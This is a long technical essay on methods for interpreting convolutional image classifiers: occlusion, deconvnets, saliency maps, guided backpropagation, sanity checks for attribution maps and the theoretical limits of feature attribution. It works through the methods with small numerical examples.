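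Most of this information lay in the scores for unlikely classes, and removing the five highest scores made little difference to the reconstructed image. In layer 6, knowing which units were active was almost enough to recover the image, even without their exact activations.

AlexNet discards a lot of information about the image. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's own weights for reconstruction, the images reconstructed from the upper layers became much more accurate. To find out whether the network uses the information its layers retain, researchers have to change the image and observe the network's output.

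### Covering parts of the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus did this by sliding a grey square over a photograph and running the network on each covered version. They recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable class. They also picked the layer-5 map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph and recorded its total activation. They print three examples:

| Correct label | What the strongest layer-5 map followed | What the answer depended on most |
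|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian (a small dog) | the dog's face | the dog's face |
| Car wheel | text on the car | the wheel |
| Afghan hound | faces | the dog |

In the photograph of the Afghan hound, the strongest map followed faces, but covering the faces affected the network's answer less than covering the dog. The classifier uses all 256 maps, so the strongest one can have almost no effect on the answer. Explaining an answer by showing the unit that responded most can therefore be misleading.

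When the square covered the Pomeranian's face but left a ball visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". The network may not have detected the ball any more strongly than before. In the softmax example with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the middle class has a probability of 11%. If the top score falls to 0 and the others stay the same, the middle class rises to 58% and becomes the most probable.

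Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates objects and doesn't rely only on the surrounding scene. The examples support this, but there are only three, and the grass map suggests that backgrounds matter too. They also say the test validates the deconvnet pictures, because the strongest map's activation dropped when the square covered the region in its picture. This confirms that the pictures mark the right place, but a picture showing the wrong pattern there would also have passed the test.

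Another objection is that grey squares are rare in ImageNet's photographs, so a drop in probability may be partly a response to the unfamiliar square. The square also adds edges. In the white post example, a grey patch (value 0.5) three pixels high and two wide over the bottom right corner covers only black pixels, but its left side creates a new edge that raises the bottom right pooled number from 0 to 1.5.

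Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) had a similar problem in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* when they tested networks on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but the researchers could not tell how much of the gap was due to the missing texture, because such networks generally perform poorly on images unlike those they were trained on.

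Zeiler and Fergus used the same square everywhere, and for most positions on the Pomeranian photograph the answer stayed correct, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the low probability when the square covered the face. The obvious explanation is the loss of the face. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. If a unit takes the larger of two numbers and both are 2, covering the source of either one leaves the unit's output at 2.

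### The same part in five dogs

Older recognition systems often had an explicit step for matching parts, such as the eyes and nose of a face, between images. AlexNet has no such step, and Zeiler and Fergus wondered whether it did something equivalent anyway. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part in each, for example the left eye. For image $i$ and layer $l$, the change in the activations is

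$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l-\tilde x_i^l$$

where $x_i^l$ are the activations for the whole image and $\tilde x_i^l$ those for the covered one. They then compared the signs of these changes between every two dogs and counted the units where the signs differed. If covering the eye changes four units by +, 0, −, 0 in one dog and by +, 0, 0, 0 in another, they differ in one unit out of four. A low score means that covering the part had a consistent effect.

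| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes score more than a third lower than random parts. Zeiler and Fergus infer that the network establishes some correspondence between the parts of different dogs. In layer 7, the difference almost disappears, which they suggest may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

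Position may explain both results more simply. In photographs of dogs facing the camera, the left eye is usually in about the same place. Each layer-5 unit responds to a fixed area of the image, so covering the same place would change many of the same units, whether or not the network identifies an eye there. If the random patches were in different places in different photographs, they would score higher for this reason alone. Layer-7 units are not tied to a fixed position, and the advantage is nearly gone in that layer. Covering one random position in all five photographs would have been a fairer comparison.

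Five dogs are also very few. Zeiler and Fergus left the test out of the version they published at a conference in 2014.

### Texture and shape

People commonly cited deconvnet pictures as support for the usual account, in which later layers assemble parts into the shapes of objects. Geirhos and colleagues tested it against the alternative that networks mostly recognise textures. They used style transfer, a program that repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two clues disagree. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

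| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

AlexNet was the most evenly balanced of the four networks, and GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are later and deeper. Zeiler and Fergus's network was very similar to AlexNet, so their pictures of object parts conflict less with these figures than the paper's title suggests.

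The preference also depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time.

Several groups have since objected to the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image. The texture also carries colours and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first point. Networks scored higher on shape when the researchers removed the conflicting texture from the background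 and left the shape unchanged.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the clue a network follows in a conflict may not be the one it needs for ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

| What they did to the photograph | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
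| Smoothed away fine texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Cut it into 3×3 pieces and shuffled them | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Cut it into 6×6 pieces and shuffled them | 76% | 28% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, which the 6×6 shuffle destroys. But this test is open to the same objection as the grey square, because cutting a photograph into 36 pieces adds many false edges. They acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results. Networks given the modern training also saw more heavily altered images, so they may have done better because of practice with odd images as well as a different use of shape.

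The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues count a wall of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, so some of what they call texture is what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with the object in nine shuffled pieces, which fits both Geirhos's claim that the overall outline is not essential and the success of BagNets. But the newer results are evidence against the idea that these networks mostly need fine surface detail.

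Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often couldn't recognise the textures in the conflict images and agreed only weakly with one another about them. The researchers also object to the score because it is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same "80% shape" score as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

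The replacement test by Kim and colleagues shows shape and texture separately, in cleaner images, and measures how high the network ranks the correct class. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, or almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old test. This is partly because the researchers chose some categories that networks could recognise well by shape, such as clocks, and others that networks could recognise well by texture, such as strawberries. A network that can use either clue alone may still favour one when the two conflict.

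The deconvnet pictures show that a photograph of a dog's face strongly activated a unit, but not whether the unit needed the arrangement of eyes and nose or just the fur and dark spots, because the switches restore the arrangement either way.

### Removing layers and retraining

Zeiler and Fergus's last experiment concerned the whole design. They removed layers from their copy of AlexNet and trained each reduced network from scratch. The errors, in per cent, were:

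| Layers removed | Top-5, validation | First guess, validation | First guess, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 40.5 | 35.1 |
| 7 | 18.4 | 40.0 | 27.4 |
| 6 and 7 | 22.4 | 44.8 | 27.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 22.1 | 45.4 | 41.8 |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1 | 71.3 | 71.1 |

Removing layers 6 and 7 connects the last layer directly to layer 5 and eliminates about four-fifths of the network's weights. Removing layers 3 and 4 eliminates only 3 or 4% of the weights, but it raised the top-5 error by almost as much as removing layers 6 and 7 did. Removing all four layers gave an error of 50.1%, compared with the roughly 26% expected if the two increases added up. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that a minimum depth matters more than any particular layer.

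The number of weights alone can't easily account for the collapse. The network without layers 6 and 7 has an error of 22.4%, and removing layers 3 and 4 as well takes away only 15 to 20% of its remaining weights, though that includes about 70% of the weights in the convolutional layers. A four-layer network with more feature maps per layer would have been a better test of depth, but the paper doesn't report training one.

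The training errors suggest that the two removals did harm in different ways. Without layers 3 and 4, the network also did worse on the training images, so it was less able to learn the task. Without layers 6 and 7, it did better on the training images but worse on new ones, which is overfitting. AlexNet applies dropout, which protects against overfitting, to those two layers. Some of the extra 4.3 points may therefore come from losing dropout rather than from losing anything the layers computed. The comparison is imperfect because dropout raises the training error if it is active when errors are counted. The identical 27.4% in two rows may also be a copying mistake.

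Retraining limits what the experiment can show about AlexNet itself. If layer 4 of the intact network separated fur from feathers, a network trained without that layer might learn to do this in layer 5, with little increase in error. That small increase wouldn't mean that layer 4 did nothing in the original. Each row of the table describes a different network with different weights, so the table shows which designs can learn the task but not what each layer does in the trained AlexNet.

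Removing layers without retraining would have revealed little about what they did. Layer 5's filters were trained on the 384 feature maps of layer 4, and connecting them to the 256 maps of layer 2 would produce meaningless output regardless of what layers 3 and 4 did. Removing single units disrupts the network less, since the rest of it still receives the right kind of input.

Another comparison did keep the trained weights. Zeiler and Fergus fixed their improved network and trained only a simple classifier on the activations of one layer at a time, much as the R-CNN team did for the top three layers. On the 256 categories of Caltech-256, accuracy rose steadily:

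| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.6% | 39.6% | 46.0% | 51.3% | 65.6% | 71.7% |

Layers 3 and 4 of this network each make the categories easier to separate. On the smaller Caltech-101 dataset, accuracy stopped improving at layer 5, where it was 86.2%, compared with 85.5% at layer 7.

However, a deep network also needed many training images to perform well. With 30 training images per category on Caltech-101, the network with fixed ImageNet weights and a new classifier reached 86.5% accuracy. The same eight-layer architecture trained only on the Caltech images reached 46.5%.

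## Class images and saliency maps, 2013

Most of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures concern units in the middle of the network. Training ties each unit in the last layer to a class that people chose. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made two kinds of picture for these last-layer units in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). A class image is a synthetic image with a high score for one class. A saliency map shows how strongly a small change in each pixel of a photograph would change a class score. Both methods use the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels.

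The University of Oxford team trained a narrower version of AlexNet, with 64 first-layer filters instead of 96. Its top-5 error was 17.7%, slightly lower than the 18.2% of a single AlexNet.

### An image for each class

Class images are activation maximisation applied to the last layer. Le and colleagues had needed labelled photographs to find out which of their units responded to faces. Here the training labels had already settled which unit stands for geese. For a class $c$ with score $S_c$, the search looks for

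$$\arg\max_x\; S_c(x)-\lambda\|x\|^2$$

where $\|x\|$ is again the norm and $\lambda$ sets how much a strong image costs. The penalty replaces the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues had used. For the linear unit with weights $(2,-1,2)$, the best image is $w/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1.5$ this is the same image as with a norm of 1, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the same pattern with more contrast.

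The search starts from an image of zeros. The network had been trained on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so an image of zeros represents that average. Simonyan and colleagues added the average back to the final image.

They maximised the class's score from before the softmax because its probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall. In the earlier example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave the first class a probability of 84%. If the search changes the image so that the other two scores fall to −2, the probability rises to 99%, although the first score is still 3 and the image is no more like a goose. The team also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less striking.

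The published class images look more like collages than photographs. Parts of the object appear several times, in different places and sizes, and the colours are unnatural. The "goose" image has several goose-like shapes but no complete bird. Simonyan and colleagues comment that one image captures different aspects of the class's appearance. The formula doesn't limit an image to one goose, so the search will add a second neck if doing so raises the score by more than the penalty.

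The images are good evidence that goose-like shapes raise the goose score. They are much weaker evidence about how the network recognises geese in photographs, because the network can process a synthetic image differently from a photograph and still give it a high score. Geirhos and colleagues later found this for the class units of Inception V1.

### From a class score to a saliency map

A saliency map concerns one photograph. Simonyan and colleagues start from the simplest possible classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

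$$S_c(x)=w_c^Tx+b_c$$

In this case the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters for the class. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near a particular photograph $x_0$ one can approximate it by one. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(x)\approx S_c(x_0)+w^T(x-x_0),\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient, computed in one backward pass. They apply only to this photograph, whereas the linear classifier uses the same weights for every image.

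A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so there are three derivatives. The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest of the three in absolute value:

$$M_{ij}=\max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $k$ runs over red, green and blue. If the derivatives are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the saliency is 0.7. The map therefore doesn't show that more green in this pixel would lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten crops and mirror images of each photograph. This is still far quicker than sliding a grey square over the picture, which requires a separate run of the network for every position. As they note, Baehrens and colleagues had already used gradients in a similar way to explain the answers of Bayesian classifiers, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010).

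The Oxford team expected pixels with high saliency to lie on the object. But if a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate saliency map would mark the water.

### A pixel that matters but has no gradient

The Taylor approximation is reliable only for small changes, and covering a pixel is a large one. Take an image of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the score

$$S=1-\max(0,\;1-2x_1-x_2)$$

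The score rises with either pixel until it reaches 1 and then stays there. A unit in this flat region is saturated. For the image $(0.8, 0.2)$ the sum $2x_1+x_2$ is 1.8, so the ReLU outputs zero and the score is 1. Darkening either pixel slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the saliency map is black. But turning only the first pixel black lowers the score to 0.2, while turning only the second black leaves it at 1.

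The first pixel clearly matters in the sense that covering it destroys most of the score, and the saliency map misses this completely.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe two later methods that people proposed partly to deal with saturation. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient. This can't help in the example, since 0.8 times zero is zero. The other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image $\bar x$, often a black one, to the photograph:

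$$(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The two-pixel image starts black and brightens in proportion to $\alpha$, and its score reaches 1 when $\alpha=1/1.8\approx0.56$. The gradients are 2 and 1 until then, and zero afterwards. The first pixel therefore gets $0.8\times2\times0.56=0.89$ and the second gets $0.2\times1\times0.56=0.11$. These add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the image and the black baseline. A method is called complete if its attributions always add up to this difference. The second pixel gets 0.11 even though turning it black would not change the score.

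### Finding objects without box labels

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the ImageNet localisation contest of 2013. For each of the network's top five predictions, they took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background's. They used a standard program, GraphCut, to divide the photograph into object and background based on these samples, then drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They needed the colour samples because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face.

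| Entry | Training used boxes? | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2013 | Yes | 29.9% |
| Saliency maps, 2013 | No | 46.4% |
| The Oxford group's own entry, 2012 | Yes | 50.0% |

The saliency-map entry beat Oxford's 2012 entry, even though its network was trained only on the names of objects and the 2012 entry was trained with boxes. The two Oxford entries also differed in naming, which may explain some of the lead, because an answer in this contest counts as correct only if both the name and the box are right. The 2012 entry used part models and hand-designed features, and no team with hand-designed features had a top-5 naming error below 26.2% that year.

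A rough calculation suggests that the 2013 entry's lead of 3.6 points may come entirely from better naming, with boxes of about the same quality. If it named objects as well as the network with 17.7% error, it had the right name for about 82% of photographs. It had both the right name and a good box for 53.6%, which is 65% of those it named correctly. The 2012 entry had the right name for at most 74% and both for 50%, so its boxes were good for at least 68% of the photographs it named correctly. Matching the boxes from part models is still a good result for a method trained without any box labels.

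The program could have done well even if the saliency maps were inaccurate in detail, because GraphCut fills in whatever has the right colour and many ImageNet photographs show one large object near the middle. Simonyan and colleagues don't report how well it would do with its samples taken from the middle and the edges of each photograph, regardless of saliency.

### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

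Simonyan and colleagues also showed that their gradient and Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet are nearly the same calculation. Both go back through a convolution with the same flipped filter. At a max-pooling step, the derivative is 1 for the largest number and 0 for its neighbours, so backpropagation sends the signal to the same place that a switch records. In the six-by-six example with the white post, the deconvnet picture has 2 and −2 in the same six places where the gradient has 1 and −1. The deconvnet's values are twice as large because it started from an activation of 2.

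The two methods differ at a ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the way up, because a small change there has no effect. The deconvnet ignores that input and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. Suppose the inputs to two ReLUs were −1 and 2, and the signals coming back are 3 and −4:

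| Rule | The signal passes where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input was positive | (0, −4) |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | (3, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0) |

Only the first row gives true rates of change. Raising the second input slightly would lower the score at a rate of 4, but the other two rules remove this value. The deconvnet also passes a 3 to an input even though small changes to that input have no effect on the score. Springenberg and colleagues call the results of the other two rules an "imputed" version of the gradient.

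"Striving for Simplicity" introduced guided backpropagation because its network had no pooling and so no switches. The network had twelve convolutional layers and under 10 million weights, yet its first-guess error was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%. Its first layer did not learn the usual striped filters, which appeared only in the third. Without switches, the deconvnet gave no recognisable pictures for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation gave sharp ones, because the record of which ReLUs were active supplies the position information that switches otherwise provide.

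The main argument for the method was that its pictures were sharp, and plain saliency maps are very noisy by comparison. But the previous section's objection to switches also applies to the record of which ReLUs were active. Both are computed from the photograph, so a sharp picture may show little more than the photograph itself.

### Why the sharper pictures ignore the class

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel gave VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network from Oxford, a photograph of a tabby cat and made pictures for the winning class and several random classes. The saliency map changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. Measurements on 10,000 ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern.

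A small network shows why. It applies four filters, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, to a patch of two pixels with values $(1,0)$. Only the first two give a positive sum, so only their ReLUs are active. The network has two copies of each filter, one with a weight of +1 towards the class score and the other with −1.

- For the gradient, both copies of each active filter send a signal back, and they cancel. The picture is $(0,0)$.
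- The deconvnet keeps the positive signals from all four filters, active or not, and the filters add up to $(0,0)$.
- Guided backpropagation keeps only the active filters with positive signals. Their sum is $(1,1)+(1,-1)=(2,0)$, which is the patch itself, twice as strong.

For another class one could swap all the +1s and −1s. Guided backpropagation would still give $(2,0)$.

The filters here are neatly arranged, but random filters also work. The filters that respond positively to a patch all point roughly towards it, so their average points straight at it. Nie and colleagues proved that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whatever the class. About a thousand filters are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1 if each is 3×3×3. The gradient and the deconvnet produce noise in such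 a network.

Max pooling makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation. The largest number in a neighbourhood nearly always comes from an active ReLU, so the switches send the signal back only to active units. When Nie and colleagues added pooling to a random network, its deconvnet pictures changed from noise to a recognisable cat.

Small filters are important too. Guided backpropagation restored the image less well in a random network with a fully connected layer of 70,000 units than in the convolutional network with 64 filters, even though the researchers had shrunk the image to make the task possible.

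The proof doesn't cover trained networks, for which the argument is more approximate. After training, the convolutional filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the picture shows only part of the photograph. Which part it shows hardly depends on the class. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers but gave its fully connected layers random weights, the guided backpropagation picture looked almost the same as in the trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the saliency map a lot but barely changed the other two pictures.

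The finding about classes doesn't transfer directly to Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, which started from single units in the convolutional layers, not from class scores. The pictures for the grass map also left out the objects in front, so they weren't plain copies of the photographs. But according to Adebayo and colleagues, Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found in 2016 that some pictures of this kind don't distinguish well between units either. A deconvnet picture can suggest which region a unit responded to, but its sharp outlines are poor evidence that the unit detected those outlines.

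### Randomised weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, devised two tests for the same concern that work on any kind of attribution map. In the first, they took a trained Inception v3, a later ImageNet network, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the top layer down. They made a new map after each step. If a map hardly changes as the learned weights are replaced, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

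In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels of MNIST's digits and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothes. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though on new images the networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan, for example, looks the same whether the network learned from real or random diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

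| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still marks the digit |

Grad-CAM, a method from 2016, weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score over that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, which gives a coarse picture of the important regions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this picture by guided backpropagation to make it sharper. It failed the same tests that guided backpropagation failed.

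The result in the third row of the table occurs because handwritten digits are white on a black background, and black pixels have the value zero. Multiplying the image by even a completely random gradient leaves the background at zero and keeps the digit's shape. A person would see a digit and might take the map for a sensible explanation. But once the top layers are random, the signs of the map's values, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class, no longer agree with the original map at all.

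Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness, and found them strikingly similar. Even the true gradient can trace edges in a network with one convolutional layer, because the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the ReLUs around it are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge.

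These tests are easy to pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, describes them as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that fed the weights into a random-number generator and printed the resulting noise would pass both. Passing therefore shows only that the gradient map depends on what the network learned, not that it helps people understand the network.

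Later work repaired some of the methods that had mixed results. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a modified version of gradient times input that correctly loses the outline of a bird or a digit when the weights or labels are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that integrated gradients responds to random weights without the multiplication by the image, which supports the explanation that the outline came from the multiplication. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check the maps of an image classifier with a newer design.

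### Can a map predict what a change will do?

The sanity checks test whether a map depends on the network. A more demanding test is whether people can use the map to predict what the network does when an image changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large group of methods, such predictions are not guaranteed to be better than random guessing.

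The group contains every method that is both complete and linear. Linear means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's share depends only on its own function. The group includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others. The plain gradient doesn't belong because its values need not add up to any particular total.

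An image with one pixel shows the difficulty. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.5 and the baseline is black. In network A, the score is twice the pixel value. In network B, the score rises from 0 to 2 as the pixel brightens from 0 to 0.25, and then falls at a rate of 4. Both networks score 0 for a black pixel and 1 at 0.5, so a complete method must assign the whole difference of 1 to the pixel in both. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the score in A and lowers it in B. The gradients are 2 and −4, so a method that measures only the effect of small changes to the pixel can distinguish the two networks.

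The theorem extends this to many pixels and to any two kinds of behaviour one might want to distinguish. Suppose someone looks at an attribution and decides whether the network behaves in way 0 or way 1. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of a correct decision for networks of the first kind, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance for the second. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

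A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 and 0.5. The theorem requires the set of possible networks to include functions made of a few straight pieces, like B. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how the methods do on networks that people actually train. To test that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images and changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. They used the attributions to predict whether a brighter pixel raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. SHAP, integrated gradients and two other methods were close to guessing on both tasks. So was the plain gradient, even though it is exact for small enough changes. On tables of data, such as credit records, the gradient and similar local methods sometimes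 did much better than guessing.

The results for images count against reading a saliency map pixel by pixel, but few people read one that way. They mostly use the map to see whether the network responded to the dog or to the cushion, and Bilodeau and colleagues didn't test whole regions on images. They advise choosing a specific question first, then running the network on enough altered inputs to answer it. For ten pixels, and a network whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive pixel over 90% of the time without false alarms. Zeiler and Fergus's grey square is a version of this approach that takes less computation.

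Groups of pixels may also be easier to handle in theory. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that assign one share to a whole group. The paper contrasts the positive result with Bilodeau and colleagues' work, which gives only negative results for the standard methods. Grouping seems sensible for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

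### The dispute in 2026

Correlated features cause a further problem, which Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard as a failure of the whole field. Suppose the class $y$ is 0 or 1, and a shadow of random strength darkens the object. A background pixel records the shadow's strength, $x_2$, and a pixel on the object has the value $x_1=y-x_2$. The best classifier adds the two, since $x_1+x_2=y$. Its gradient is 1 for both pixels, so a saliency map marks them equally. Yet the background pixel on its own carries no information about the class, and the classifier uses it only to remove the shadow's effect from the object pixel.

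Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or something in front of the object could be suppressors in photographs. They list several popular methods that give weight to suppressors, including gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP. A person who sees the background highlighted might conclude that the network confuses the object with its surroundings, and reject a classifier that is working correctly.

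The gradient describes the classifier correctly in this example. Editing only the background pixel changes the score at a rate of 1, but when the shadow itself deepens, both pixels change and the score stays the same. Whether the background pixel matters therefore depends on whether one is asking about the network's formula or about the world the photographs come from, and a saliency map can show only whether it matters to the formula. Haufe and colleagues argue that people mostly want to know about the world, for example when they look for faults in the training data or for new medical signs. That seems right for medicine. For someone who wants to know how a network computes its answer, a method that hid the background pixel would be worse, because the classifier can't work without it.

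Retraining also changes the maps. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 test of attribution on networks that read electrical recordings of the heart, found that maps from networks with different random starting weights had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks were accurate. Equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of a recording, so their maps could differ without being wrong. But a doctor hoping to learn a new sign of disease from one network's map would want to check it against maps from several others.

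According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), this conflict can't be avoided when features are strongly correlated. If two equally good networks rank two features in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to each network must differ between them, so it can't also be stable. A computer has checked the four-line proof.

Haufe and colleagues want developers to state which question a method is meant to answer before they design it, and then to test it on artificial data with a known correct explanation. Simonyan and colleagues had asked a quite precise question in 2013, which was which pixels need the smallest change to affect the class score the most. The expectation that those pixels would show where the object is was a separate claim that needed its own test.

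## Single units against random combinations of units, 2013

Saliency maps start from a class score, but most of the other methods so far start from a single unit in the middle of a network. In a 2013 paper better known for its second finding, adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether single units deserve this attention. They replaced the unit with a random combination of all the units in its layer. The images that scored highest on the combination seemed to have just as much in common as those that scored highest on a single unit.

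### Two searches through the same images

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of a layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $\mathcal I$ be a set of images kept out of training. The usual search finds the images that activate unit $i$ most:

$$x'=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal I}\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Since $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the result is simply the unit's activation. The other search uses a list $v$ of random numbers instead:

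$$x'=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal I}\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$$

The activations of $n$ units are the coordinates of a point in an $n$-dimensional space, so researchers call $v$ a direction. A single unit is also a direction, along one axis of that space.

A layer with two units is enough to try both searches. The last two columns mix the units with the weights given at the top:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) | Direction (0.8, −0.6) |
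|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Dog on a sofa | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Red car | 0 | 6 | 4.8 | −3.6 |
| Blue car | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | −2.2 |
| Dog in a car | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |

The top two photographs for unit 1 show dogs, and those for unit 2 show cars. The direction (0.6, 0.8) ranks the dog in a car first and the red car second. The direction (0.8, −0.6) has the same top two photographs as unit 1, so someone who saw only those photographs couldn't tell it from a single unit.

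Szegedy and colleagues ran both searches on a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. One unit's top images were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke, and another's were nearly all 2s. Random directions gave similar results. One direction's top images were 2s, another's were almost all 5s, and a third's were a mix of 3s and 2s, which both have a round stroke at the upper right. On AlexNet, with ImageNet's validation photographs, the sets of top images for units and for random directions also both looked meaningful.

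"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a high layer, and that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the meaning. It compared this with programs that represent each word as a list of numbers. Relations between words appear as directions in the space of these lists, and rotating the whole space preserves them.

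### Why a random direction can look meaningful

The team did not score the comparison. They looked at each row and described what its images shared, and such descriptions are easy to come up with after seeing the images. The team's caption for the row of 2s describes the direction as sensitive to a loop at the lower left, but "the digit 2" would fit as well. They state that they chose their pictures of adversarial examples strictly at random, but they say nothing similar about these rows.

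Arithmetic also suggests that the top images for a random direction should look alike, whether or not the direction means anything. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction of length 1 gives each unit a positive or negative weight of about 1/16. Suppose all photographs of Leonbergs activate the same 16 units with strength 1. Each photograph then gets the same value, the sum of those units' 16 random weights, which is typically about 0.25 in size. Photographs of other classes activate different units and get different sums. Among 1,000 classes, the largest sum would be about three times the typical size, and photographs of that class would fill the top of the list.

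This only requires the layer to give similar activations to similar images. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already shown this by finding the images whose activations were nearest to each other, so the result for random directions added less than it seemed to.

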